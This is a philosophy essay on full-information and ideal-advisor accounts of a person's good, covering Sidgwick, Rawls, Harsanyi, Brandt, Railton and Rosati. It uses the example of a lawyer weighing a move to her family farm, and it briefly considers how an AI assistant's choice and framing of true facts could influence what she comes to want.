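# Full-information and ideal-advisor accounts of the good when an AI supplies the information

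## What is a full-information account of a person's good?

A full-information account is a theory of well-being that says a person's good is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned about them without mistakes. Norlin (1995), reviewing a well-known attack on such theories, described someone who comprehends her situation and the lives open to her with her imagination as well as her intellect. That hypothetical person is the informed self, while the actual self is the person as she is now, with gaps in her knowledge and false beliefs.

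A person's good, in the sense used here, is what makes her life go well for her, which can differ from what is morally right. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger may do an admirable thing and be worse off for it. Because a well-informed person might still want to give the kidney, most full-information theorists count only some of her informed wants towards her good. It has proved hard to say which ones to count, as Sobel (2009) concedes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* about a view he defends.

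### From what she wants to what she would want

The simplest theory in this family says that a person's good is whatever she actually wants. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, notes that historians often credit it to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that each man calls good whatever he desires. Some writers now consider the desire theory, in its various versions, the dominant view of well-being among economists and philosophers. The theory is appealing because it is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will.

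But suppose she wants to drink from a glass on the table because she thinks it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. This case, which crazy88 and a co-author use in an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, seems to refute the simple theory, since getting what she wants would poison her.

A defender can reply that she wants the glass only as a means to water, and that the theory should count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood has a case that gets round this reply. A man is dying for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for itself, and it will still make him ill. Heathwood also offers the simple theory a way out: eating the pie is good for the man in itself and bad for him on the whole, because the illness will frustrate so many of his other desires, such as the desire to go on a hike. That is a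 decent answer for the pie. It has a harder time with wants that are missing. Sobel imagines that he would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and has no desire to. Pineapple would do him good, and nothing he now wants counts in its favour. (One could say that eating it would create a desire and satisfy it in the same mouthful, though by then the theory is no longer reading his good off the wants he has.)

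The usual repair is to count what a person would want if she were informed. If she had known about the bleach, she would have left the glass alone. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how quickly this condition expands to require more. Knowing about one option is arguably not enough, because she might prefer another that she has never heard of. She must also be able to understand what she learns. Even then, someone choosing between two films can know all the facts about both and have no idea how either would affect her, so the theory starts to require experience of the options too. She must also reason correctly from her ends to the means. Philosophers call these changes together, from the actual self to the informed one, an idealization.

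Idealization solves the bleach case but creates problems in others. Suppose she wants to see a film tonight and doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the times is plainly good for her. But her informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, so the theory as it stands implies that looking them up would do her no good. Acquired tastes raise the same problem. Heathwood quotes James Griffin, a philosopher broadly friendly to informed desires, who pointed out that giving him caviar now would do him no favours, even if he might want it with an educated palate. In both cases, imagining the person as fully informed changes the needs that the theory is supposed to assess.

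So a second repair changes the question. We stop asking what the informed self wants for her own situation and ask what she would want the actual self to want or pursue. The informed self knows the film times, but she also knows that the actual self does not, and she would tell her to look them up. Theories with this structure are ideal advisor accounts, a name that comes from Connie Rosati, one of their main critics. Peter Railton gave the best-known version in 1986, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) takes its title from the mistake he meant to avoid. Adapted from Shemmer's formulas, the three stages look like this, where *x* is anything she might want or do:

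- *x* is good for her if and only if she wants *x*.
- *x* is good for her if and only if she would want *x* once she had full information about it and about what would follow from it.
- *x* is good for her if and only if her informed self, considering her actual situation, would want her to want *x*.

Few people in this debate think the third line is free of problems. Zhuang raised a new objection in 2025 in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

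### Sidgwick, Rawls and Harsanyi

Sobel finds the idea behind these formulas already in John Stuart Mill, who proposed to settle which of two pleasures is better by asking people acquainted with both. The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick was the first to state it carefully in terms of desire, in *Methods of Ethics* (first published 1874).

Sidgwick began with Hobbes and a man drinking champagne that is sure to disagree with him. The man foresees the headache but does not feel it in advance, so the thought of it does not move him. Even without the headache, the thing he desires may disappoint him when it comes. What someone desires is therefore only "apparent good". To get from apparent good to real good, Sidgwick supposed that the person had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what attaining the thing would be like.

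Sidgwick then asked about a person's good on the whole, with every consequence counted. He defined a man's future good on the whole as what the man would want now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and fully grasped them in imagination. Sidgwick relied on what the man would want now, rather than on whether he later regrets his choice, because some ways of living change what people want. A man may sink into "the life of a contented pig", feel no regret up to the day he dies, and have missed something better.

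Sidgwick never quite settled on this account. He admitted that it was "somewhat paradoxical" to suppose that people mean anything so elaborate when they talk about someone's good, and he thought it closer to common sense to say that one's good comes with an implicit command of reason to pursue it. The formula appealed to him because it mentions only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no separate judgement of value. Later writers mostly adopted it without his reservations.

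John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), openly borrowed the idea and applied it to whole plans of life. On his account, the best plan for a person, which he called the objectively rational plan, is the one she would adopt with full information, and it determines her real good. A person who does as well as anyone could with the information she has follows a subjectively rational plan. If it turns out badly, she has nothing to reproach herself with. Rawls added two points that matter for choosing a career. An occupation gives a person new wants over time, so she chooses some of her future desires when she chooses her work. She should also keep deliberating only as long as the likely improvement in her plan is worth the time and effort, so a sensible person normally stops well short of full information.

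The economist John Harsanyi carried the same thought into welfare economics. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he defended preference autonomy, the principle that the final test of what is good or bad for someone can only be her own wants and preferences. He also accepted that people sometimes want things that are very bad for them. To reconcile these claims, he distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she possessed all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. A later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which is useless against the type he has, when medicine A is the best treatment. Ron's actual preference is for B, but his informed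 preference is for A, and Harsanyi concludes that Ron's true interests go with the informed preference. Harsanyi acknowledged that nobody can observe an informed preference directly, as one can observe what Ron asks for, so somebody has to work it out.

### Does informed wanting make a thing good, or only show that it is?

Two people can accept every verdict of a full-information account and disagree about why the verdicts are true. In Sobel's pineapple example, both agree that pineapple would be good for him and that he would want it if he knew the taste. The first accepts the grounding reading, on which pineapple is good for him *because* he would want it if he knew, and no further fact makes that desire correct or incorrect. The second accepts the tracking reading, on which his informed desire is evidence of a good that doesn't depend on it. She might be a hedonist, who thinks that pleasure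 is the only thing good in itself, and say that pineapple is good for him because he would enjoy it.

The two readings disagree when what a person would desire with full information differs from what he would enjoy. Suppose a man knows exactly how pineapple tastes and would enjoy it, but on full reflection does not care about that enjoyment at all. The hedonist will say that he is passing up something good for him and that his informed desire is a poor guide in this case. On the grounding reading, he is passing up nothing good, because his informed desires determine what is good for him.

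Sobel insists that subjectivists, who think that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, need the grounding reading. Philosophers have long disputed whether subjectivists can accept it and still explain why informed desires deserve more weight than actual ones. The choice of reading also affects how damaging an objection is. crazy88 and the co-author point out that a definition of the good has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while a technique for finding out what is good for someone can be useful if it is reasonably accurate. An imaginary case in which the informed self goes badly wrong may therefore refute the definition but show only that the technique is imperfect. The grounding reading also allows for rough methods, since someone who holds that her informed wants constitute her good may still have to guess, from limited evidence, what they would be.

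### Dana asks an assistant

Dana is a city lawyer whose parents would like her to take over the family farm, and she is trying to decide whether to leave her job. On a bad day at the office, she wants the farm very much. Her picture of it comes largely from childhood summers. She does not know what the farm earns or owes, what the work is like in February, how much she would miss law, or how hard it would be to return to it after five years away.

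If Dana's good were whatever she actually wants, it would change with the kind of day she was having. A full-information account asks what she would want if she knew all of this and could imagine both lives vividly. An ideal advisor account asks what the informed Dana would advise the actual Dana to do. The informed Dana has no use for a trial month on the farm, since she already knows how it would go, but she might advise the actual Dana to try one. Rawls's remark about occupations applies too. Ten years of farming would probably give Dana a farmer's wants, so her contentment by then would not settle whether she had chosen well, any more than the contentment of Sidgwick's pig does. If the informed Dana would choose the farm, that settles where her good lies on the grounding reading, while on the tracking reading it is strong evidence, perhaps of the satisfaction she would find in the work,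 and further evidence could outweigh it.

Dana, however, has to decide this spring with the knowledge she can get. She describes her situation to an AI assistant and asks what she should know before deciding.

These theories take the information as given. Sidgwick's man foresees the consequences, Rawls's planner reviews the relevant facts, and Harsanyi's chooser has them all. None of the three had much reason to ask who supplied the facts, because someone who has every relevant fact has missed nothing through another person's selection. Dana gets a page or two from the assistant, containing perhaps a dozen of the thousands of truths that bear on her choice. A few are described vividly and the rest flatly, and the answer may open with the farm's debts or with her parents' hopes. The selection, order, wording and vividness of the facts make up the presentation of the information, and Dana controls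 very little of it. If what she ends up wanting depends on the presentation, the assistant has influenced the result even though everything it told her was true.

Human advisors also choose which facts to present. Dana's mother and a partner at her firm would each leave things out, but Dana knows roughly what each of them hopes she will do and can weigh one account against the other. An AI assistant is different partly because she knows much less about why it answered as it did, and partly because of its scale. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published at the end of September, puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. Most of that use surely has nothing to do with leaving a career, but if one user in a thousand brought a question like Dana's, 1.2 million people a week would be getting their facts from one company's systems.

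## How do Brandt's and Railton's accounts work?

Sidgwick, Rawls and Harsanyi said little about how learning the facts would change anyone's desires. The American philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton tried to explain this, and much of the later criticism is about their accounts. Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) described a procedure that a person could at least begin to carry out on herself. Railton's two essays from 1986 imagined an advisor who already knows everything about her.

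### Brandt's test for desires

Brandt wanted to criticise desires using only facts and logic. David Hume had argued that reason can fault a desire only if it rests on a false belief or picks a means that will not work, so a desire for something for its own sake is beyond criticism if it involves no such mistake. Brandt replied that, as a matter of psychology, information can weaken or strengthen even such desires, so we can ask what would happen to a desire if the person fully took in the facts. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this exposure to the facts or be produced by it, and irrational if it could not survive.

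Brandt used the term "cognitive psychotherapy" for repeatedly confronting a desire with relevant and available information, in "an ideally vivid way" and "at an appropriate time". The name is misleading, since he did not mean a clinical treatment.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), the information available to a person is whatever she could in principle learn from the scientific theories and methods of her own time, which is far more than she knows but still far less than everything. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, adds that Brandt had a second, weaker standard for people who do the best they can. Someone is objectively rational if she uses all the available and relevant information, and subjectively rational if she uses the beliefs her present evidence supports.

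Brandt's test counts only the information available at the time, so the same desire can pass in one period and fail in another. A man who loved smoking in 1890 could not have learned that it causes lung cancer, so his desire may well have passed. The same desire a century later may well fail, although smoking already caused lung cancer in 1890. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes raise the question of why Brandt leaves out truths that science has yet to establish. In Brandt's defense, it would be unfair to call a man irrational for ignoring what nobody knew. That supports his use of the word "rational", but it does much less to show that the smoking was good for the man.

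Brandt also needed a way to pick out the relevant facts without relying on anyone's opinion of what matters. As Piper describes it in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he used a causal test, under which a fact is relevant to a desire if awareness of it affects the desire. This keeps values out, but it can also exclude facts that seem relevant. Piper imagines wanting to drink oneself into oblivion and then reading in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If the desire doesn't change at all, the article was irrelevant to it by this test, and nobody can complain that the drinker ignored relevant information.

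The rest of the definition concerns how she takes in the facts. An ideally vivid representation requires her to be alert, get plenty of detail and have no doubt that it is true, so a line in a leaflet about the risks of debt would not be enough. Brandt asks for repetition because a single exposure rarely undoes a habitual desire. The appropriate time seems to depend partly on whether she is alert and partly on whether she has the desired thing in mind. If Dana thinks about February mud only while she is contentedly drafting a contract, the thought may not affect the wish she has on a bad afternoon.

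### Why mistaken desires should fade

Brandt's confidence in the method rested on the psychology of conditioning. People come to want many things because they once experienced them together with something pleasant. Piper gives the example of an infant who associates condensed milk with being looked after and, as an adult, craves it so much that she neglects friendship and other sources of comfort.

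Brandt described three ways that further conditioning can undo what earlier conditioning taught. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant accompanies the thing a person likes, replacing the pleasant experience that used to accompany it. In inhibition, the pleasant experience stops accompanying the thing, until the thing no longer attracts her. In discrimination, she reminds herself how the thing differs from others that resemble it. Piper considers discrimination the most important of the three for Brandt, presumably because it needs only thought. On this theory, an adult who keeps noticing that condensed milk and affection are different should crave the milk less.

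Brandt sorted mistaken desires into four kinds, which Piper illustrates roughly as follows:

- Some desires depend on false beliefs. A woman wants to be a stockbroker because she thinks her parents' great wish is for her to be financially secure, and then discovers that they care more about whether she is happy.
- Some come from advertising or the surrounding culture and not from any experience of the thing. A man dislikes the idea of a low-prestige job that he would find quite satisfying if he did it.
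- Some generalise from an untypical example, as when a person whom a dog once bit assumes that all dogs are apt to bite.
- Some go back to severe deprivation early in life. Someone who grew up poor may be driven to pile up money long after she has enough.

The method works best on the stockbroker, but her case hardly counts against Hume, who had already allowed that a desire may rest on a false belief. The other three cases are harder. Someone afraid of dogs usually knows that most dogs don't bite. Brandt can reply that knowing this is different from picturing it vividly and repeatedly, but whether picturing it would help is an empirical question. Piper doubts that it would in cases of deprivation. A rich woman who thinks back on her poor childhood may end up congratulating herself and becoming more attached to her money.

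Brandt accepted that some desires, if learned early and firmly enough, might survive any amount of reflection, and his definition counts these as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. A compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, or an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, might keep the desire however often they were reminded of the harm. Sennett suggests that we could instead call a desire irrational if facts would alter it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and neither if they would have no effect. These definitions use the words better, but they leave the theory unable to settle whether drinking is part of the alcoholic's good, which a theory of the good should ideally do.

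Brandt also worried that his test might count too many desires as irrational. Every learned desire comes from some more or less accidental association, so perhaps the right reminders could weaken any of them a little. His own examples include a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. To protect such desires, he counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders "would actually diminish it". Piper objects that this doesn't distinguish what would happen from what could, because what *would* happen is still hypothetical. That seems hasty, since whether a drug could conceivably lower a patient's blood pressure and whether it would do so are different questions, even if nobody ever gives it to him.

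### Keeping other people's values out

If a desire fades during this process, Brandt wants to be able to attribute the change to the facts, so he restricts other influences. In the wording Sennett quotes, he rules out "influence by prestige of someone", the "use of evaluative language", any "extrinsic reward or punishment", and "artificially induced feeling-states like relaxation". Any of these could let values affect the result. Suppose a senior partner tells Dana that she would be wasting herself on a farm, and her wish to go there weakens. This may be because she admires him or because the word "wasting" stung, but in neither case has she learned anything about farming.

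Brandt's exclusions are fairly narrow. He excluded *extrinsic* rewards, such as a bonus for staying at the firm, but Dana should still consider the satisfactions of the work itself. He also excluded artificially induced moods, but not the dread she feels when she pictures the farm's debts. He could hardly have excluded that dread, because vivid pictures nearly always stir some feeling, though they can also mislead. The condition about prestige needs the most care, because Dana can't find out what the farm owes without taking somebody's word for it, perhaps an accountant's. Presumably she may believe the accountant about the debts but should not let his prestige lead her to want the sort of life he admires. She would have to make the same distinction with an AI assistant.

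Piper points out that the procedure still isn't entirely free of values, since it ranks thinking and self-scrutiny above intuition and spontaneous self-expression. She regards this as harmless because any rational discussion assumes the same ranking. Another of Sennett's objections looks more damaging. Brandt drew his evidence from actual therapies, many of which combine presenting facts with quite different techniques, but he kept only the facts. Sennett calls this illegitimate. Even if patients improve under the combined treatment, we don't know how much they would improve from the facts alone.

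### Railton's fully informed advisor

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) acknowledged a debt to Brandt but expected him to reject much of the result. Many philosophers treat facts as hard and values as soft, and Railton's larger aim, described in the companion essay *Facts and Values* (1986, reprinted 2003), was to "harden up values". By this he meant showing that a person's good has two features we expect of ordinary facts. It does not depend on what she believes about it, and it can affect what she experiences and does.

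Railton starts from an actual person, A, and imagines an idealized version of him, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body and mind, circumstances and history, including the scientific laws that apply to them, and he never errs in choosing means to his ends. Railton drops Brandt's restriction to the science of the day and his course of repeated reminders. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's actual condition and circumstances.

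Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling in a foreign country and feels miserable. He craves a tall glass of milk, a familiar drink that he hopes will settle his stomach. He is homesick and dehydrated, but he can't detect the dehydration by introspection, and milk would make it worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus knows all this. He also knows that plenty of clear liquid would soon make Lonnie feel better and even help with the homesickness, and he knows how distasteful Lonnie would find it. Weighing all this, Lonnie-Plus might well want to want clear liquids if he were to step into Lonnie's place. If so, clear liquids are in Lonnie's objective interest, and Railton defines what is good for a person as what would satisfy one of his objective interests.

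Lonnie-Plus considers Lonnie's present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, as well as his health. If Lonnie found clear liquids so revolting that he could never keep them down, Lonnie-Plus would give different advice.

Railton holds that Lonnie has this interest because of certain facts about him, and not because Lonnie-Plus wants it for him. These are the facts Lonnie-Plus would go by, such as Lonnie's dehydration, his tastes and the effects of the drinks he could get. Railton calls them the reduction basis. He compares the case with uranium. Suppose a perfectly informed physicist would assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay. She would do so because the laws of physics and the state of the sample make it one fifth, and her opinion has no effect on the sample.

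This makes Railton hard to place between the grounding reading and the tracking reading. If the informed self's wants do not make a thing good, he cannot hold the grounding reading in its plain form. But while a hedonist can say what is good for Lonnie (pleasure) without mentioning anyone's informed wants, Railton identifies the facts that matter as the ones that would shape A+'s advice. Without A+, he has not explained why Lonnie's dehydration bears on his good and his shoe size does not. He suggested that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs might one day make A+ unnecessary, but he had no such theory. Railton sounds closer to the grounding reading in the formula Shemmer quotes from *Facts and Values*, where he writes that a person's good "consists in" what that person would want himself to want or pursue.

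Shemmer objects that Railton never says by what standard the informed self, A+, should give advice. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but this shows only what suits John. Similarly, if an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would suspect him of wishing his actual self ill. Railton can't solve this by adding that A+ is benevolent, because benevolence means wanting someone's good, and a person's good is what Railton set out to explain.

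The version in *Moral Realism* partly answers this complaint. A+ has to imagine being in A's place himself, so he needs no particular goodwill towards anyone else. It is less clear how many of his own informed tastes he takes with him. Railton concedes that A+ may find it psychologically impossible to set his present desires aside, and he treats this as a measurement problem. Even asking people about their preferences tends to change the preferences they report, and giving someone complete information about himself could change them much more.

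### How experience can correct a want

Lonnie never meets Lonnie-Plus, and Railton does not think he has to. As the story continues, Lonnie gives in, drinks the milk and feels much worse. He then sees a shop sign for 7-Up, which is familiar, and drinks two bottles. His mood improves within a few hours. He buys more for the night and wakes up feeling much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up, a local lime soda, or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After enough trips, he wants clear liquids instead of milk when he feels this way, though he may never find out that dehydration was the trouble.

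In what Railton calls the wants/interests mechanism, people try things, and the wants that lead to satisfactory results tend to last. Brandt's procedure changes a desire by making someone think hard about information, whereas Lonnie's desire changes with hardly any thought. The mechanism also lets a person's good help explain what happens, as Railton's project requires. Suppose Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear liquids from the start and recovers while Lonnie is still listless. Both men did what they wanted. Railton argues that Tad did better because his wants matched his interests better, not because of what either man believed about the match.

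Railton's general argument for the mechanism is evolutionary. Humans would not have lasted long if they could not bring their wants at all close to their basic needs. He grants that this has only a "breezy plausibility", and that a person can easily live a normal life without ever discovering some of her most fundamental interests. Culture helps by passing on what earlier generations learned, but it can also instil wants that conflict with a person's interests. Railton still cautiously predicts that people will usually judge their own interests better than third parties do, that they will improve with experience, and that agreement about what is desirable will be widest where people are most alike and where trial and error works well.

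Trial and error works well for drinks because Lonnie can try several in a day and feels the effects by evening. Railton extends the idea to careers with the example of an undergraduate who takes courses in mathematics and philosophy and finds that philosophy suits him better. But he admits that trial and error becomes less reliable as the link between a choice and its results becomes more indirect. It works badly for Dana's choice because, although she can spend a month on the farm, she cannot live ten years as a farmer and ten as a lawyer before choosing.

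### Dana's choice under each account

Suppose Dana applies Brandt's test to her wish for the farm. She gathers what anyone could find out this spring, including the accounts, the winter hours and how other lawyers fared when they tried to return after a long break. She goes over it in detail, repeatedly, including on the bad afternoons when the wish is strongest. Her childhood summers are not typical of farm life, so her wish may weaken once she has compared them with the winters often enough. She must also test her attachment to the law. Part of it may be a feeling that farming is beneath her, which she picked up in the city rather than from any farm, and that part may fade too. Brandt counts whatever desires remain as rational.

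Railton puts the question to Dana-Plus, who knows all of this and much that Dana could not find out, such as whether Dana would come to enjoy the winter work by her third year. Dana-Plus says what she would want to want if she were in Dana's place. If she finds the two lives equally appealing, then on Railton's view they are equally good for Dana.

The two accounts will often agree, but they can disagree when a relevant fact is beyond the science of the day. Suppose Dana has a spinal weakness that no existing scan can show, and ten years of lifting would cripple her. Her desire for the farm can pass Brandt's test, because the weakness is not available information. Dana-Plus knows about it and would very probably want Dana to want something else. Railton's account surely gives the better answer here about what is good for Dana, although it can't help her decide this spring.

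The two accounts can also disagree about a stubborn desire. Suppose that Dana's parents nearly lost the farm when she was small, and that she has dreaded life without a salary ever since. If no reminder weakens the dread, Brandt has to count it as rational, and it weighs in favour of the law. Railton's Dana-Plus does not have to endorse it. If a few good years on the farm would cure the dread, she may want Dana to stop being guided by it. If nothing would cure it, she may want Dana to keep the salary, because Dana would dread life on the farm too much to enjoy it. Railton's account can treat the dread as one more fact about Dana. That seems right, but it requires letting Dana-Plus approve or disapprove of Dana's desires, which Brandt never lets anyone do.

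Finally, Brandt and Railton differ in how they treat the word "good", which Brandt proposed to replace with "rationally desired". Sennett reports Brandt's claims that people can use the new term to make every identifiable point they use "good" to make, and also to make points for which "good" is not flexible enough. Sennett suspects that the first claim relies too heavily on "identifiable", since Brandt could dismiss any point his substitute fails to capture as one that nobody can identify.

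Railton stays closer to ordinary usage than Brandt does. He presents his account of what a person's good consists in as intuitively plausible, partly because people who wonder whether something they want is really good for them tend to suspect that they know too little about it. But he accepts some surprising verdicts. If a person's constitution made something repulsive essential to his flourishing, Railton would call it morally or aesthetically bad but still allow that it was good for him. Sobel lists both Brandt and Railton among the philosophers who propose their accounts as revisions of the ordinary concept, so the contrast in the bottom row of this table is one of degree.

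| | Brandt | Railton |
|---|---|---|
| How much information | What the science of the day could tell Dana, if it affects her desire | Everything about Dana and her circumstances, including the relevant scientific laws |
| Who answers | Dana herself, after repeated and vivid reflection | Dana-Plus, her fully informed self |
| The question | Would this desire survive the reflection, or arise from it? | What would you want to want if you were in Dana's place? |
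| Definition or reform | An open reform, with "rationally desired" in place of "good" | An account of what her good consists in, with some revision of the ordinary concept |

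## Does a fully informed self speak for the actual person?

Dana-Plus knows far more than Dana, and the knowledge may have changed her. Dana could reasonably ask why the wishes of such a different person should determine what is good for her. Connie Rosati raised this objection in her 1995 article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, where she also argued that nobody could be fully informed in the way these accounts require.

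The objection starts from a claim that many full-information theorists share, that nothing is good for a person unless she is able to care about it. This is usually called internalism about a person's good. Railton wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that his good might fail to engage him in any way (quoted in Hawkins 2019, *Internalism and Prudential Value*). Robert Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, finds the same intuition behind desire theories generally, that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

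Hawkins gives the example of Samia, who writes for a newspaper. Various people say that being a writer is good for her in itself, but she gets no pleasure from writing, it leaves her depressed and drained, and she sees no value in it beyond the pay. Given these facts, it is very difficult to go on believing that being a writer is good for her in itself.

### Rosati's argument

Rosati's complaint is that full-information accounts break this rule. Her argument, which Norlin summarises, goes roughly like this:

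1. Something can be good for a person only if she is able to care about it.
2. What she is able to care about depends on how she would respond when calm and aware of the information available to her.
3. To comprehend fully the lives open to her, her informed self needs emotional capacities that she may lack.
4. With those capacities, the informed self may want things for her that she could not care about even when calm and aware, and she may not care what the informed self wants either.
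5. So the informed self may want something for her that is not good for her.

In Rosati's case, a woman we can call Joan freely points out her friends' faults. She knows they dislike it, but only as a fact, the way she knows the boiling point of water. To fully understand what living this way is like, her informed self must empathise with the friends and feel some of their discomfort. The informed Joan will then probably want the actual Joan to say less. But the actual Joan lacks this empathy, so the advice may not move her. Norlin compares her to a person who hates chocolate and need not order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

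Joan might still follow the advice without sharing the concern behind it, as people follow a doctor's orders about cholesterol. Norlin calls it an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their informed selves wanted for them. Most probably would care about money and health, because there the informed self is pursuing ends they already have, whereas the informed Joan has an end that Joan doesn't.

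The case must be changed slightly before it bears on Joan's own good. If the informed Joan wants the actual Joan to be tactful for her friends' sake, a full-information theorist can disregard that want, as he might disregard a wish to give a kidney to a stranger. The objection is more serious if the informed Joan wants something for the actual Joan's own sake, such as the close friendships that tact would make possible, and the actual Joan cannot see what she is missing.

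Railton's partial answer is to ask what the informed Joan would want to want if she were in the actual Joan's place, where she would have no more empathy than Joan has. Such a person might not benefit from close friendship, just as Lonnie would not benefit from clear liquids if he could never keep them down. Tubert defends a similar view of reasons for action in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*. On this view, the advice of a more rational version of the agent depends too much on her actual psychology to give her reasons unconnected to her motives.

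This helps if Joan cannot change. But suppose she could learn empathy with a few years' effort. The informed Joan, who already has it, would probably want her to make the effort, while the actual Joan might still see no point in trying. Whether empathy can be good for her then depends on how much change we allow when we ask what she is "able" to care about.

### Ordinary optimal conditions

Rosati allows rather little idealization. She asks what a person could care about under "ordinary optimal conditions", in which, as Norlin reports, the person is free of emotional distress and knows the information available to her. Dana does not meet these conditions on a bad afternoon at the office, or before she has looked at the farm's accounts. She may meet them on a quiet Sunday once she has read the accounts, though she will still have her own temperament and blind spots. Rosati denies that something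 is good for Dana if she could not care about it even then.

This restricts what Dana could care about, but not which facts matter. No scan can show the spinal weakness imagined earlier, so Dana will not know about it on her quiet Sunday. But she can care about being able to walk at fifty, and a warning about her back would make sense to her at once. Rosati's argument counts only against advice that relies on concerns Dana could not have without a different character.

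In her 1996 paper *Internalism and the Good for a Person*, Rosati developed this into what she called two-tier internalism. On this view, something is good for a person only if she would care about it for herself in suitable idealized conditions and, in ordinary optimal conditions, would care about what she would want in those idealized ones. Sobel rejects the proposal but stresses that it still relies on idealized desires, provided that the actual person finds the idealized conditions authoritative when "sober and aware". If Joan, thinking calmly, would like to know what an empathetic version of herself would make of her life, that verdict may count, but it does not if she regards empathy as a kind of damage to her mind.

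Norlin points out that Rosati's argument applies only to accounts on which the informed self knows everything about her options. Rosati might accept the result if we asked instead what Joan would want if she knew everything *she* is capable of knowing. Norlin treats the choice between these versions as largely a matter of detail. It seems to matter more than that, because the limited version may build Joan's blind spot into the standard by which we judge her life. If she is incapable of knowing what close friendship is like, we can't count its absence as a loss by that standard.

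### Better off dead

In 1994 Sobel raised a worry about the informed self's attitude to the actual one. As crazy88 and the co-author explain, the informed self has experienced a kind of perfection and may conclude that her actual self is so limited that the actual self would be better off dead. They compare this with how we might view our life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We might be unable to judge that life fairly because it would be so much harder than the one before it. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes good for a person, but he worries that the informed self would recommend it because of the difference between the two lives, however good the actual one was in its own right.

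gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper on LessWrong, passes over this argument as an obvious anthropomorphism. That would be fair if the judge were a calculating device with no capacity for contempt. But the informed self is supposed to be Dana, since Dana would otherwise have little reason to listen to her, and Dana is human. A theorist who removes the contempt and keeps the rest of her feelings has to explain why contempt counts as an error, and it isn't obviously an error of fact or logic.

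Hawkins, for other purposes, distinguishes two senses in which a life can be good: the minimal sense that the good in it outweighs the bad, and the more ambitious sense that it is better than most. Dana's life may fall far short of what Dana-Plus has known and still contain much more good than bad. If Dana-Plus wishes Dana's life were over, she may have confused the two standards.

However, only some full-information theorists can say this. On the tracking reading, Dana-Plus can be wrong about how good Dana's life is, but on the grounding reading there is nothing beyond her informed wants for her to misjudge. A defender of the grounding reading would have to show that the idealization itself rules out the contempt, perhaps because a vivid enough grasp of Dana's life would include how much Dana enjoys it. Railton's question about taking Dana's place helps with the choice between the farm and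 the law, because Dana-Plus can compare those two lives. It helps less with the choice between Dana's life and death, because someone about to lose most of her understanding might well prefer to die.

### Untried flavours and personal ideals

Sobel later defended idealized desires against a charge of alienation much like Rosati's. He does not want butter pecan ice cream now, but he would like it if he tried it. He argues that this shows it suits him, and nothing about this good seems alien to him. When parents tell a child to try something because she might like it, they are appealing to the child's own tastes. Visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and Sobel thinks it would be "genuinely weird" to avoid asking because the desires they would form from the answer seemed alien. On his view, an idealized desire is not alien if the actual person's own motives would respond to a more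 accurate picture of the option.

This is a good answer for much of Dana's decision. She has never got up at five to feed animals in the dark, and she may turn out to love it. The answer is less convincing for Joan. Sobel already has the palate for butter pecan and needs only a spoonful to find out whether he likes it, but Joan would have to acquire the palate first. Sobel also says that people are "typically" not alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. That is plausible, and it would be enough for someone using informed desires as a guide to a person's good, but a definition of that good also has to cover atypical cases like Joan's.

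Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, offered a reply that covers more cases. Rosati had objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivational system, so they cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Someone may hold an ideal that conflicts with most of what moves her. Beaulieu replied that a person's ideals are also part of her motivational system. Suppose Joan is blunt but would like to be a good friend. An informed self who has gained empathy is then closer to something Joan already wants, so that self's advice has some authority for Joan.

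This reply works in a great many cases, since most people have ideals of some sort. It fails if Joan's ideal is fearless honesty, because she will then see the informed self's tact as a decline.

Beaulieu also argued that the changes a person would undergo in becoming fully informed are beneficial. If a change counts as beneficial because the informed self approves of it, the argument is circular. The approval may also show little, since a man who has sunk to living like a contented pig may approve of what he has become. If a change counts as beneficial regardless of anyone's approval, then what is good for Joan depends on a standard other than informed desire. That is compatible with the tracking reading but not with the grounding reading.

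### Must a person be able to care about her good?

Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, attacks internalism, the assumption on which Rosati's argument rests. He examines five independent arguments that Rosati gives for it and finds that none succeeds. He agrees with her that two-tier internalism is the best way to state the idea, but argues that it is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

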